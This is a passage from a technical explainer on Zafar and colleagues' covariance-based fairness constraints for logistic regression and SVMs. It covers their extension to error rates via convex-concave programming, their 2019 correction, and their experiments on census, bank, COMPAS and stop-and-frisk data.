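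Here ξᵢ measures how far person i falls short of the correct side of the margin, and the constant C sets the weight of this shortfall in the objective. The fairness constraint is the same as before. The objective is quadratic and all the constraints are linear, so standard quadratic programming software can solve the problem.

### The kernel version

Many classification problems have no good straight boundary. A kernel SVM replaces each person's features x with a much longer list Φ(x), which may contain products and powers of the original features, and fits a flat boundary in that larger space. This boundary can be curved in terms of the original features. Since Φ(x) may be infinitely long, the software never computes it. It uses a kernel function k(x, x′), which measures how similar two people are and equals the dot product of Φ(x) and Φ(x′).

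The score of a person x is then a weighted sum of their similarities to the people in the training set:

d(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ yⱼ k(x, xⱼ).

Training chooses one number αⱼ per person instead of θ. The score is linear in these numbers, so the covariance is too, and the constraint is still two linear inequalities. In their 2019 version, Zafar and colleagues minimise ½αᵀGα − Σαᵢ, where G is the table of similarities yᵢyⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ). Each αᵢ must lie between 0 and C, the sum Σyᵢαᵢ must be zero, and the covariance must stay between −c and c.

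This formulation has a flaw, though, because it adds the fairness constraint to the "dual" of the ordinary SVM problem. The dual is the problem in terms of α. It has the same optimal value as the original problem, and solving one solves the other. Adding the constraint first and then taking the dual would give the score an extra term to offset the difference between the groups' averages. The two orders give different classifiers whenever the constraint has any effect. The classifier from this formulation respects the covariance limit, but it may not have the lowest SVM objective among the classifiers that do.

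### Several attributes, and attributes with several values

To limit unfairness by sex and by age at once, one adds a separate covariance constraint for each. Each constraint is linear, so the problem remains convex.

For an attribute with more than two values, such as race, Zafar and colleagues use one-hot encoding, which turns an attribute with k values into k yes-or-no attributes. The census data have five racial categories, so the classifier gets five constraints, each comparing the mean score of one category with the mean score of everyone else. If c is zero, all five categories must have the same mean score. One of the constraints is then redundant, because if four categories match the overall mean, the fifth must match it too.

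Using the same c for every category makes the constraint much looser for small ones. The category "Other" contains 353 people, fewer than 1% of the total, while "White" contains 86%. With c = 0.01, the mean score of white people may differ from everyone else's by up to 0.08, but the mean score for "Other" may differ by up to 1.29. In their experiments with race, Zafar and colleagues avoid this by first measuring each category's covariance in the ordinary classifier and then setting each threshold to the same fraction of it. The factor p(1 − p) is on both sides and cancels out, so a fraction of 0.2 means that every category's gap in mean score can be at most a fifth of its size in the ordinary classifier.

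Separate constraints on sex and race can still leave black women, for example, with a much lower mean score than other groups. Zafar and colleagues suggest adding a constraint for each combination of values. With two sexes and five racial categories, that makes ten constraints, some of them for very small groups.

### Limiting the loss instead

If the labels are closely related to the sensitive attribute, a tight covariance limit may make the classifier too inaccurate to be useful. The authors therefore offer a second formulation, which they connect with the legal idea of business necessity. It turns the problem around:

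minimise |(1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) θᵀxᵢ|

subject to L(θ) ≤ (1 + γ) L(θ*).

L is the loss, θ* is the solution of the ordinary training problem, and γ is the extra loss the user will tolerate, as a fraction of L(θ*). If the ordinary classifier has a loss of 400 and γ is 0.05, training minimizes the covariance over all classifiers with a loss of at most 420.

As Zafar and colleagues write, γ = 0 gives the greatest fairness possible without any loss in accuracy. However, logistic regression normally has just one set of weights with the lowest loss, so γ = 0 returns the ordinary classifier. The setting can improve fairness only if several classifiers are tied for the lowest loss.

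As long as the smallest covariance is above zero, both formulations produce the same classifiers. If γ = 0.05 leads to a covariance of 0.03, setting c = 0.03 in the first formulation gives the same weights. The formulations differ once γ is large enough to reduce the covariance to zero. Many classifiers may then have zero covariance and an acceptable loss. All are equally optimal under the second formulation, so the solver may return one that is less accurate than necessary. A sensible remedy is to switch to the first formulation with c = 0. The second formulation also minimises only one covariance, so anyone with several sensitive attributes has to decide how to combine them; fairensics uses only the first.

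A limit on the total loss still allows large changes for individuals. In particular, the classifier may equalise the groups by refusing people whom it would otherwise have accepted. The authors' per-person version gives everyone a separate limit:

Lᵢ(θ) ≤ (1 + γᵢ) Lᵢ(θ*) for every person i.

Someone who repaid and whose score under the ordinary classifier is 2 has a loss of 0.127. If γᵢ = 0, their score cannot fall. If γᵢ = 1, their loss may double, which lets the score drop to about 1.24. The score could reach the boundary only if γᵢ were at least about 4.5.

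According to Zafar and colleagues, γᵢ = 0 ensures that a person's probability of a positive classification is at least as high as before, but this holds only for people whose label is positive. For someone with a negative label, such as a borrower who defaulted, a higher score means a higher loss, so γᵢ = 0 prevents the score from rising. Their experiments use a more direct condition to protect the people in one chosen group whom the ordinary classifier accepted. As the code in fairensics shows, the experiments require these people's scores to stay above zero, whatever their labels, and apply the individual loss limits to everyone else.

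Limits on each person's loss restrict the classifier more than a limit on the total loss, which allows a large increase for one person to be offset by small decreases for many others. Zafar and colleagues warn that accuracy may drop further for the same level of fairness. If nobody in the better-off group is allowed to lose a loan, the bank can equalise the rates only by making more loans to the other group, including to people who are less likely to repay.

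### What the Pareto guarantee covers

Zafar and colleagues state that their method finds a Pareto optimal trade-off, meaning that no other weights would lower the loss without raising the covariance, or lower the covariance without raising the loss. Convexity matters here because it ensures that the solver finds the lowest loss for each value of c.

A bank, however, is interested in how many of its decisions are right and how many people it accepts from each group, and the guarantee covers neither. Suppose that moving the cut-off slightly would correct a few decisions and bring the acceptance rates closer together, improving both accuracy and the p% ratio. The covariance would stay the same, since it doesn't depend on the cut-off, but the loss would rise, because training has already chosen the cut-off with the lowest loss. The new classifier would therefore be worse by the standard of the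 guarantee. This means that a "Pareto optimal" classifier can be worse than another on both measures that matter to the bank.

Zafar and colleagues write that they have only observed the relation between covariance and the p%-rule empirically, and that an exact mapping would be hard to derive because it depends on the classifier and the dataset. The guarantee also applies only to the people in the training set, because new applicants will have somewhat different averages.

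### Lowering the covariance by shrinking the scores

The covariance depends on the size of the scores, but decisions depend only on their sign. Multiplying all the weights by 0.2, including the one for the cut-off, shrinks every score and the covariance to a fifth. No score changes sign, so every applicant gets the same decision. In the example, the weights (1, 0) give a covariance of −0.5, and (0.2, 0) give −0.1. With c = 0.1, the constraint rules out the first classifier and permits the second, even though both accept the same people.

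The loss discourages shrinking the weights. When the score of a borrower who repaid falls from 2 to 0.4, their loss rises from 0.13 to 0.51. For a borrower who defaulted, the same change in score lowers the loss from 2.13 to 0.91. In a classifier that is right most of the time, the increases outweigh the decreases. Training can meet the limit by changing the direction of the weights, shrinking them, or both, and it uses whichever combination adds the least loss.

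Shrinking the weights can account for much of the reduction in covariance. Suppose the ordinary classifier has the weights (1, 0) and, for simplicity, the loss increases equally fast in every direction from there. With c = 0.1, the best permitted weights are the nearest ones, (0.36, 0.32). They give years at the address some influence, but they are also less than half as long as the original weights. Stretching them back to the original length gives about (0.75, 0.66), which makes the same decisions if the cut-off is stretched too, and has a covariance of −0.21. So the change of direction reduced the size of the covariance from 0.5 to 0.21, and shrinking reduced it further to 0.1, which would make the classifier seem five times fairer to someone who looked only at the covariance.

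If c is zero, shrinking the weights can't satisfy the constraint, because a fraction of a non-zero covariance is still not zero. The direction of the weights has to change, unless all the weights on the features vanish. The problem therefore affects only the intermediate values of c, which people use to trade fairness against accuracy. It also affects the formulation that limits the loss, since training can use up part of the permitted extra loss by shrinking the weights. In an SVM, shrinking raises the objective even less, because the term ‖θ‖² penalizes large weights.

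One remedy is to limit the correlation, which is the covariance divided by the standard deviations of the sensitive attribute and of the scores. Shrinking the scores doesn't change it. In the example, the correlation is about −0.71 for both (1, 0) and (0.2, 0), and about −0.35 for (0.36, 0.32), so by this measure the constraint with c = 0.1 halved the association between group and score. The standard version of the method in *fairml* (2023), a package for the statistical language R, limits the correlation instead of the covariance so that the limit is on a scale from 0 to 1. But a limit on correlation is not convex, so the package's code, in *R/zlrm.R*, solves the covariance problem repeatedly with different values of c until the correlation is close to the one the user asked for. The user can set a more meaningful limit, but the available classifiers are still those that the covariance constraint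 produces.

When the limit is exactly zero, the code skips the optimisation and drops every feature whose covariance with the sensitive attribute is not exactly zero. In the bank's case, it would drop both savings and years at the address and give every applicant the same score, although the original constraint with c = 0 allows the weights (1, 2). Hardly any feature in real data has a covariance of exactly zero, so users of the package who want the original constraint at its strictest need a very small limit instead of zero.

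## How was the constraint extended to error rates?

To equalise error rates instead of acceptance rates, Zafar and his co-authors applied the covariance constraint only to the classifier's mistakes. This makes the training problem non-convex, so the solver may not find the best classifier. The version they published in 2017 also contained an error, which they corrected in 2019.

### Measuring only the mistakes

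Labels are +1 or −1, so the product y·d(x) is positive when the classifier is right about a person and negative when it is wrong. Zafar and colleagues define

g(y, x) = min(0, y·d(x)).

This quantity is zero for every correct decision. For a mistake, it is minus the person's distance from the boundary.

To count only false positives, they multiply y·d(x) by (1 − y)/2. This factor is 1 for people whose true label is negative and 0 for everyone else:

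g(y, x) = min(0, (1 − y)/2 · y·d(x)).

For false negatives, the factor is (1 + y)/2. The table shows all three versions for four borrowers.

| Borrower | Score d | Label y | g, all errors | g, false positives | g, false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, repays | 2 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepted, defaults | 2 | −1 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Refused, would repay | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Refused, would default | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

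The new constraint limits the covariance between z and g:

−c ≤ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) g(yᵢ, xᵢ) ≤ c.

Training still minimises the ordinary loss. A bank that wants equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates adds one constraint for each. As before, the classifier needs the sensitive attribute only during training.

The algebra from the acceptance-rate version shows what this covariance measures. Let e₀ and e₁ be the two groups' overall error rates, and s₀ and s₁ the average distances of their mistakes from the boundary. A group's average g is then −e·s, and the covariance is

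p(1 − p)(e₀s₀ − e₁s₁).

The constraint compares each group's error rate multiplied by the average distance of its mistakes from the decision boundary. If group 0 has an error rate of 10% with mistakes at an average distance of 2, and group 1 has an error rate of 20% with mistakes at an average distance of 1, the covariance is zero. Zafar and colleagues write that equal error rates bring the covariance close to zero, but this is true only if the two groups' mistakes are about equally far from the boundary. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor still lowers the covariance without changing any decision.

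### A difference of two convex functions

In the acceptance-rate version, each person's contribution to the covariance is linear in the weights. In the error-rate version it has a kink, because g rises steadily to zero as the weights move toward classifying the person correctly, then stays at zero once the decision is correct.

To see what this does to the constraint, Zafar and colleagues split the sum by group. If N₀ and N₁ are the group sizes, then z̄ = N₁/N, and the sum becomes

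−(N₁/N) Σ g (over group 0) + (N₀/N) Σ g (over group 1).

The function g is concave, like any minimum of linear functions, although both the 2017 paper and the 2019 article state that it is convex. A convex function never rises above the straight line between two of its points. When y·d(x) goes from −1 to 1, g goes from −1 to 0, so the line is at −0.5 halfway, but g is already 0 there.

The slip is harmless. Define the depth of a mistake as h = −g = max(0, −y·d(x)), which is convex. The sum is then

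(N₁/N) Σ h (over group 0) − (N₀/N) Σ h (over group 1),

which is one convex function minus another. If g had been convex, the two groups would have swapped roles, but the expression would have had the same form. For the upper limit on the covariance, the subtracted part belongs to group 1. For the lower limit, all the signs flip and it belongs to group 0. Each limit therefore has one part that a convex solver can handle and one that it can't.

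### Solving the problem in rounds

The authors solve it with a method from *Disciplined Convex-Concave Programming* (Shen, Diamond and colleagues, 2016). "Disciplined" means that users must build their formulas from a library of functions with known curvature, following rules that let the software work out the curvature of the whole expression. In ordinary disciplined convex programming, the left side of a "less than or equal" constraint must be convex and the right side concave. Shen and colleagues still require each side to have a known curvature, but either side can be convex or concave. Their Python package, DCCP, extends the convex optimisation package CVXPY to handle sides with the wrong curvature. *Disciplined Biconvex Programming* (2025) lists several other extensions of disciplined convex programming, including one for general nonlinear problems.

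This automatic check also explains why the authors' slip about g had no effect on their results. fairensics, which wraps their code, writes each group's total as a sum of minima, which CVXPY correctly classifies as concave.

For the fairness constraint, the procedure works as follows.

1. Choose starting weights. By default, fairensics uses those of the ordinary, unconstrained classifier.
2. In each limit, replace the subtracted depths with their tangents at the current weights. For a person whom the classifier currently gets wrong, the tangent is −y·θᵀx. For a person whom it gets right, the tangent is zero. This amounts to fixing the list of that group's mistakes for one round.
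3. Solve the resulting convex problem. Each limit has a slack variable, which measures by how much the new weights may exceed it, and the objective includes a penalty of τ times the total slack.
4. Increase τ and go back to step 2 with the new weights. Stop when the objective has almost stopped improving or after a set number of rounds.

In fairensics, τ starts at 0.005 and grows by 20% each round, reaching about 38 in the fiftieth and final round. The penalty for small violations is therefore light at first and grows heavier over time.

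Tangents are a safe replacement because a convex function never falls below its tangent. The tangent can understate the subtracted depths but never overstate them, so the constraint in step 3 is at least as strict as the real one. Lipp and Boyd (2015), in *Variations and extension of the convex–concave procedure*, use this to prove that the weights satisfy the constraints after every round and the objective never gets worse. Their proof covers the basic version, which has no slack and starts from weights that satisfy the constraints.

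The version with slack can start from weights that break the constraint, as the ordinary classifier's weights usually do. But it loses both guarantees, so it can settle on weights that still violate the constraint. fairensics checks for this at the end and prints a warning with advice to test the constraint empirically or try a larger τ.

fairensics also has a trap for anyone who wants to set c. It stores two numbers for each constraint and uses the difference between them as the threshold. If a user supplies a single value, such as 0.1, the package copies it into both places, and the difference is zero. Every single value of c therefore imposes the strictest constraint, and the user has to enter two different numbers to get a looser one.

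### Why the procedure can miss the best classifier

Lipp and Boyd illustrate the problem with the function x⁴ − x². Its lowest value is −0.25, at about 0.71 and −0.71, and it has a small hump at zero. The procedure replaces x² with its tangent at the current point. If it starts at x = 1, the next rounds give 0.79, 0.73 and 0.72, approaching the right answer. A start at −1 leads to the other minimum, which is equally good. But if it starts at zero, the tangent is flat, so the procedure minimises x⁴ and stays at zero, the top of the hump.

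A fairness constraint can cause similar trouble. Suppose a bank has fixed all its weights except the cut-off t, and wants a false positive covariance of zero. Its records contain four defaulters. The two in group 0 both score 2 before the bank subtracts the cut-off, while the two in group 1 score 0 and 3. The constraint holds at t = 1, where group 0 has two false positives at a distance of 1 and group 1 has one at a distance of 2. It also holds at any cut-off of 3 or more, where the classifier makes no false positives at all, but nowhere else. (Even at t = 1, the false positive rates are 100% and 50%, because one large mistake offsets two smaller ones.)

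With a heavy penalty on slack, the procedure moves from a start at t = 1.8 to t = 1. From a start at 2.5, it moves to t = 3 and never returns to 1, even if a cut-off of 1 would give a much lower loss. A light penalty in the early rounds can help by letting the procedure cross the forbidden region in between. Lipp and Boyd recommend running the procedure from several starting points and keeping the best result. DCCP has an option for this, but fairensics doesn't use it.

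There are also exact methods, such as branch and bound, which divides the possible weights into regions and discards those that cannot contain the best solution. These are often slow because differences of convex functions can express many problems that researchers believe to be hard, including the travelling salesman problem. The faster methods cannot certify the best solution even when they find it, as Boyd notes in *Sequential Convex Programming*. A bank using one to apply the constraint would not know whether disappointing accuracy was due to the constraint or to the solver missing the best solution.

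The heuristic may do well in practice. Shen and colleagues used it to recover signals of 100 binary digits from noisy measurements, and it made about as many errors as a solver that found the global optimum with considerably more computation. But that problem has little in common with training a fair classifier. Zafar and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that their error-rate method, unlike the acceptance-rate version, does not guarantee a Pareto optimal trade-off between loss and covariance. Tightening c can therefore occasionally lower the loss, because the solver happens to reach a better solution.

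### The 2019 correction

The 2017 paper averaged the false positive covariance over the whole training set, but a false positive rate covers only the people whose true label is negative. The difference matters whenever the groups have different base rates.

Take two groups of 100 borrowers.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 100 | 100 |
| Defaulters (y = −1) | 80 | 40 |
| False positives, each at distance 1 | 20 | 10 |
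| False positive rate | 25% | 25% |

The false positive rates are equal, so there is no disparate mistreatment of this kind. In the 2017 formula, z̄ is 0.5 and every false positive has g = −1. Group 0 contributes 20 × (−0.5) × (−1) = 10 and group 1 contributes 10 × 0.5 × (−1) = −5. The covariance is the sum divided by 200, which is 0.025.

The corrected formula uses only the 120 defaulters:

(1/N⁻) Σ (zᵢ − z̄⁻) g(yᵢ, xᵢ), summed over people with y = −1,

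where N⁻ is their number and z̄⁻ is group 1's share of them. Here z̄⁻ is one third. Group 0 contributes 20 × (−1/3) × (−1) = 6.67 and group 1 contributes 10 × (2/3) × (−1) = −6.67, so the covariance is 0.

According to the 2019 article, the earlier formula "would not fully remove disparate mistreatment" when base rates differ. It can also create disparate mistreatment, as the example shows. With c = 0, the earlier constraint rules out this classifier but allows one that makes 15 false positives in each group, all at distance 1, giving false positive rates of 18.75% and 37.5%. The earlier formula equalises false positives as a share of the whole group, which raises the false positive rate in the group with fewer defaulters.

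The same correction applies to false negatives, where the new formula averages over people with y = 1. The covariance for overall errors needed no correction, because the overall error rate is calculated over everyone. fairensics includes both corrections.

The paper's experiments with artificial data could not have revealed the problem. They used 2,500 simulated people for each combination of group and label, so the base rates were equal. When base rates are equal, the old and new covariances differ only by a constant factor.

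The base rates differ in the COMPAS data, which record whether criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, reoffended within two years. About 48% of black defendants and 61% of white defendants did not reoffend. If misclassified defendants were equally far from the decision boundary in both groups, a covariance of zero under the earlier formula would leave black defendants with a false positive rate about 1.28 times that of white defendants and a false negative rate about three-quarters as high.

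### Errors and formulations the method leaves out

Zafar and colleagues left out the false discovery and false omission rates because the covariances for these rates, though easy to define, are hard to convert into convex-concave form. The difficulty comes from the denominators. The false positive rate is a share of the people with a negative true label, and the number of these people and group 1's share of them do not depend on the weights. The false discovery rate is a share of the people the classifier accepts, and this set changes with the weights.

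Suppose the bank accepts 50 applicants, of whom 5 will default, so its false discovery rate is 10%. If new weights let it accept 10 more people who will all repay, while every other score stays the same, the rate falls to 5/60, or 8.3%, even though the false positives and their distances from the boundary have not changed. A covariance for false discoveries would need to depend on the number of acceptances in each group, which jumps when people cross the boundary, as acceptance rates do. Multiplying g by weights that jump no longer gives a difference of convex functions, so the procedure above does not apply.

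The authors also did not extend their second formulation, which minimises unfairness subject to a limit on the loss. They write that standard convex-concave solvers do not support it, because the objective would be the part that is convex-concave. This seems too pessimistic. Shen and colleagues show how to move such an objective into the constraints by adding a variable. One could minimise a new variable t subject to

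−t ≤ covariance ≤ t and L(θ) ≤ (1 + γ) L(θ*).

The objective is now linear, the limits on the covariance have the same form as before, and the limit on the loss is convex. The procedure would still be a heuristic, and its result would still depend on the starting point.

The error-rate constraint could handle a sensitive attribute with more than two values, such as race, by comparing each category with everyone else, as the acceptance-rate version does. But the fairensics software doesn't support this and stops with an error message.

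### Small samples and outliers

The covariance that matters is among future applicants or defendants, but the method can only estimate it from the training set. The estimate is less reliable for error rates than for acceptance rates because only misclassified examples contribute to it.

In the 2017 experiment with the COMPAS data, the training set of 2,639 people included about 640 white defendants who did not reoffend. The ordinary classifier wrongly labelled about 17% of these, roughly 110 people, as future reoffenders. In samples of this size, the difference between two groups' false positive rates has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a classifier with equal rates in the population would often show a gap of that size by chance.

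Training makes the problem worse because it chooses the weights using the same people's data. With more features, the solver has more ways to satisfy the constraint by fitting peculiarities of the training set. Zafar and colleagues expect the method of Hardt, Price and Srebro, which works with a single score per person, to have less trouble.

Zafar and colleagues blame the small dataset for the gaps that remained when they applied their constraints to the COMPAS data in 2017. The uncorrected formula probably contributed as well. The remaining gaps in both false positive and false negative rates were in the direction the formula would produce, and they were smaller in 2019 with the corrected formula. But the later experiment also used 70% of the data for training instead of 50%, so the improvement can't be attributed to the correction alone.

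The 2019 article also warns that if a group is very small, the estimate of its covariance can be too poor for the constraint to remove the unfairness, even in a large dataset. Outliers can also distort the covariance, so the article suggests removing them before training, which it says can benefit any classifier. This advice is risky for the error-rate constraint, because the people furthest on the wrong side of the boundary are the classifier's worst mistakes. Removing them from the data could let the classifier make the same mistakes about similar people later.

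## What did the authors' own experiments find?

Zafar and his co-authors tested both constraints on simulated and real data in papers published between 2015 and 2019. On real data, the acceptance-rate constraint closed most of the gap between groups while lowering accuracy by a few points. The error-rate constraint did about as well when the classifier could use race. On the one real dataset where they also withheld race, equalising both error rates lowered accuracy by another eight points.

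### Datasets and design

The experiments differed from paper to paper. In 2015, Zafar and colleagues used US census records and a German credit file of 1,000 people. By 2017 they had replaced the credit file with a bank's marketing records, and their paper on error rates used records of criminal defendants. In 2019 they repeated the later experiments and added New York police stops. They trained on a random 70% of each dataset, tested on the other 30%, and did this five times. They reported the averages but not how much the runs varied.

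| Dataset | People | Features | Positive label | Share with positive label | Accuracy of giving everyone the same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US census) | 45,222 | 14 | Earns over $50,000 | Men 31%, women 11% | 75% |
| Bank | 41,188 | 20 | Subscribed to a term deposit | Aged 25–60 10%, others 34% | 89% |
| COMPAS | 5,278 | 5 | Reoffended within two years | Black 52%, white 39% | 53% |
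| Stop-and-frisk | 5,832 | 19 | No weapon found | Black 57%, white 17% | 50% |

The last column matters most for the Bank data, where a classifier that predicts "no" for every client is right 89% of the time. Accuracy therefore has little room to fall, and a loss of one point is larger than it looks. The groups are also unusual, because the authors call clients aged 25 to 60 the protected group although they make up 95% of the total. The better-off group is the remaining 5%, who are younger or older.

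The stop-and-frisk file covered about 84,900 people whom police stopped in 2012 on suspicion of carrying a weapon. Officers found weapons on only 3% of them, and logistic regression trained on the whole file classified almost everyone as unarmed. Zafar and colleagues therefore kept all the armed people and an equal number of unarmed ones. This raised the share of people with weapons from 3% to 43% among black people and from 15% to 83% among white people.

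### Equal acceptance rates in simulated data

For the 2019 simulations, the authors generated 4,000 people with two features each and gave about half of them positive labels. To assign groups, they rotated each person's features through an angle, calculated the probability of a positive label at the new position, and used that as the person's chance of belonging to group 1. When the angle is small, group and label are strongly correlated.

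| Angle | Covariance limit | Accuracy | Acceptance rates, groups 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | None | 0.87 | 33% and 74% |
| 45° | Looser | 0.82 | 44% and 62% |
| 45° | Tighter | 0.74 | 50% and 51% |
| 22.5° | None | 0.87 | 21% and 87% |
| 22.5° | Looser | 0.71 | 38% and 62% |
| 22.5° | Tighter | 0.60 | 47% and 46% |

The constraint worked, since the acceptance rates are almost equal in both cases. But at the smaller angle, the fair classifier lost most of its advantage over a coin toss, which would have an accuracy of 0.50. Accuracy falls this much partly because, with only two features, a covariance of zero fixes the slope of the boundary. If the groups differ in nearly the same direction as the labels, a boundary with that slope separates the labels poorly.

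A support vector machine with a curved boundary did no better on a similar test. Its accuracy without the constraint was 0.94. With a covariance limit of zero, accuracy fell to 0.83 at 45°, and the acceptance rates were 55% and 57%. At 22.5°, accuracy fell to 0.56, and the acceptance rates went from 11% and 85% to 45% and 37%. The constraint narrowed that gap to eight points but reversed its direction, and it left the classifier barely better than chance.

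### Census and bank records

Without a constraint, logistic regression in the 2019 experiments had an accuracy of 0.846 on the Adult data and predicted a high income for 26% of men and 8% of women. On the Bank data, its accuracy was 0.911, and it predicted a subscription for 25% of the younger and older clients and 6% of those in between. The p%-rule ratios were about 31% for Adult and 24% for Bank. The support vector machine gave almost the same figures.

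The authors then lowered the covariance threshold step by step. The training loss rose as the covariance fell, as expected, while the gap in acceptance rates shrank and came close to zero when the covariance did. The gaps were very similar on the training and test data, so the classifiers were not just fitting chance patterns in the training set. The plots scale the loss from 0 for the ordinary classifier to 1 for a covariance limit of zero, so they show the shape of the trade-off but not its size.

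Zafar and colleagues compared their method with three others: Kamiran and Calders's resampling of borderline cases, Kamishima and colleagues' mutual-information regulariser, and group-specific thresholds on the score of an ordinary classifier.

Resampling did worst and left large gaps. In the 2017 version of the experiment, it never satisfied the 80% rule. This fits the earlier objection that balanced training data do not guarantee balanced decisions. The regulariser was slightly worse than the covariance constraint on the Adult data and slightly better on the Bank data. Zafar and colleagues had reported a stronger result in 2015, when their classifiers clearly beat the regulariser on the Adult data and matched it on the German credit data.

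Group-specific thresholds gave the best accuracy for a given gap. But they have an advantage because, like the regulariser, they use each person's sex or age at decision time. To offset this, the authors also trained a constrained logistic regression with the sensitive attribute among its features.

| Method, with access to the sensitive attribute | Adult: accuracy | Adult: gap | Bank: accuracy | Bank: gap |
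|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance constraint | 0.839 | 9 points | 0.908 | 1 point |
| Thresholds set for equal rates | 0.828 | 1 point | 0.909 | 0 points |
| Thresholds set for a similar gap | 0.840 | 7 points | – | – |

The thresholds still did slightly better, but the difference in accuracy was so small that the authors reasonably call the methods similar. The nine-point gap remaining on the Adult data is more of a concern. It is half the original 18-point gap, and the thresholds removed nearly all of that gap while losing about one more point of accuracy.

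The covariance method was the only one of the four that the authors tried on more than one attribute. On the Adult data, they constrained race alone, with five categories, and then race and sex together. As they tightened the constraints, the share of each group predicted to have a high income became nearly equal, with what they describe as a modest loss of accuracy. The exception was the small race category "Other", where a gap remained. Only 45 of its members had high incomes, so each training set included about 30 of those 45. The authors attribute the gap to a poor estimate of the covariance.

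### Who gains and who loses

Two classifiers can have the same gap between groups after changing people's decisions in very different ways. On the Adult data, every method whose decisions were broken down by group moved some men out of the positive class and some women into it. On the Bank data, these methods only took positive decisions away from clients under 25 or over 60, and gave no new ones to clients aged 25 to 60.

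The authors explain that refusing more younger and older clients loses less accuracy than accepting more clients aged 25 to 60. The reason is the difference in group sizes. If the rates are applied to the whole dataset, closing a 19-point gap by refusing younger and older clients changes about 380 decisions, while closing it by accepting clients aged 25 to 60 changes about 7,400. The ordinary classifier predicted that each of those 7,400 clients would probably decline, so most of the new acceptances would be wrong.

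Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that this is a poor outcome for a bank that wants to find subscribers. It is also hard to see whom it helps. They therefore tested the two formulations that minimise the covariance under a limit on the loss, and raised the permitted loss until the gap on the training data disappeared.

On both datasets, the classifier with a limit on total loss rejected some people in the better-off group whom the ordinary classifier had accepted, and accepted more people in the worse-off group. The other formulation kept accepting everyone in the better-off group whom the ordinary classifier had accepted. It closed the gap between the groups by accepting more people from both, and was less accurate for the same gap.

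On the Bank data, this protection is bound to reduce accuracy considerably. If the 25% of younger and older clients who received a positive decision all keep it, equal rates require accepting at least 25% of all clients. Only 11% of clients subscribed, so at least 14% of the decisions must be wrong. Accuracy therefore cannot exceed 86%, while refusing everyone would give 89%. The Adult data don't have this limit, because the classifier accepted 26% of men, which is close to the 25% of people who really had high incomes.

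Protecting the better-off group had an even more extreme effect in the 2015 simulations. When Zafar and colleagues guaranteed that nobody in that group would lose out, the classifier could close the gap only by putting everyone in the positive class.

### Error rates in simulated data

To test the constraints on error rates, the authors simulated 10,000 people, again with two features. In the simplest case, only the false positive rates differed between the groups. The ordinary classifier had an accuracy of 0.85 in the 2019 run, with false positive rates of 25% and 4% and a false negative rate of 15% in both groups. With a covariance limit of zero on false positives, accuracy fell to 0.82 and the false positive rates moved to 15% and 10%, which removed three-quarters of the gap. The false negative rates stayed equal but rose to about 25%, so more deserving people in both groups were wrongly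 refused.

The other two simulations had gaps in both error rates. In one, group 1 is shifted upwards on the second feature, so it gets too many positive decisions and group 0 too few. In the other, group 0 is harder to classify because its positive and negative members have similar features. Each pair of rates below gives group 0 first.

| Simulation | Constraint | Accuracy | False positive rates | False negative rates |
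|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted group | None | 0.79 | 12% and 30% | 30% and 12% |
| | False positives | 0.76 | 23% and 21% | 26% and 27% |
| | False negatives | 0.76 | 25% and 23% | 23% and 24% |
| | Both | 0.76 | 25% and 23% | 23% and 24% |
| Harder group | None | 0.81 | 30% and 7% | 26% and 13% |
| | False positives | 0.76 | 22% and 26% | 33% and 13% |
| | False negatives | 0.74 | 69% and 5% | 13% and 12% |
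| | Both | 0.58 | 80% and 85% | 2% and 1% |

With a shifted group, removing one gap also removes the other, because both come from the second feature and the classifier can remove them by giving that feature less weight. If a classifier used only the first feature, with its cut-off halfway between the classes, all its error rates would be about 25%. The constrained classifiers come very close to that.

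When one group is harder to classify, no single feature causes the unequal error rates. To reduce false negatives in group 0, the classifier has to accept more of its members, including many who should be rejected, and the group's false positive rate rises from 30% to 69%. Hardly any classifiers satisfy constraints on both rates. The resulting classifier accepts about 90% of people, so it makes almost no false negatives and a great many false positives in both groups. Its error rates are nearly equal across groups, but it is of little use. Accepting everyone would give an accuracy of 0.50.

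The same simulation gave better results in 2017, when Zafar and colleagues reported an accuracy of 0.69 and gaps of one and six points with both constraints. The later correction to the covariance formula cannot explain the difference, because the base rates in the simulation are equal. The solver may well have stopped at a worse classifier in 2019.

The 2017 paper also tested classifiers that used each person's group as an input. In the simulation with the shifted group, this raised accuracy from 0.75 to 0.80 with similarly small gaps, and group-specific thresholds did equally well. In the simplest simulation, using the group while constraining only false positives raised accuracy from 0.80 to 0.85 but opened a gap of 25 points between the groups' false negative rates. A classifier that uses the group can reduce one group's false positives by applying a stricter standard to that group alone,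 which also rejects more of that group's deserving members. Without access to the group, the classifier could not do this, and the false negative rates stayed equal.

### Defendants and police stops

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, and the news organisation ProPublica compiled the dataset to examine it. The authors trained a new classifier rather than testing the tool's own scores. They used ProPublica's five features: age group, sex, race, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony. Every method in this comparison could therefore use race, so the experiment did not test a group-blind classifier.

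In 2019, the ordinary classifier had an accuracy of 0.664. It wrongly predicted reoffending for 35% of the black defendants who did not reoffend and 17% of the white ones. It missed 32% of the black defendants who did reoffend and 61% of the white ones. The simulation with the shifted group showed the same pattern, and in both cases constraining one error rate also narrowed the gap in the other. Here, constraining only false positives cut the gap in false positive rates from 18 points to 3 and the gap in false negative rates from 29 to 10.

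The police data follow this pattern as well. The positive class is "unarmed", so a false positive is an armed person the classifier would let go, and a false negative is an unarmed person it would stop. The ordinary classifier let go 38% of armed black people and 11% of armed white people, and it stopped 19% of unarmed black people and 31% of unarmed white people. Both kinds of mistake favoured black pedestrians in this sample, which is the reverse of the usual complaint about stop-and-frisk. A likely reason is that police had found weapons on a larger share of the white people they stopped.

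The table gives the 2019 results for constraints on both error rates. Each gap is the rate for black people minus the rate for white people, in percentage points.

| Data | Method | Accuracy | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Ordinary classifier | 0.664 | 18 | −29 |
| | Covariance, using race | 0.654 | −2 | −3 |
| | Group-specific thresholds | 0.632 | 2 | 1 |
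| | Heavier penalties | 0.615 | −19 | 13 |
| Stop-and-frisk | Ordinary classifier | 0.751 | 27 | −12 |
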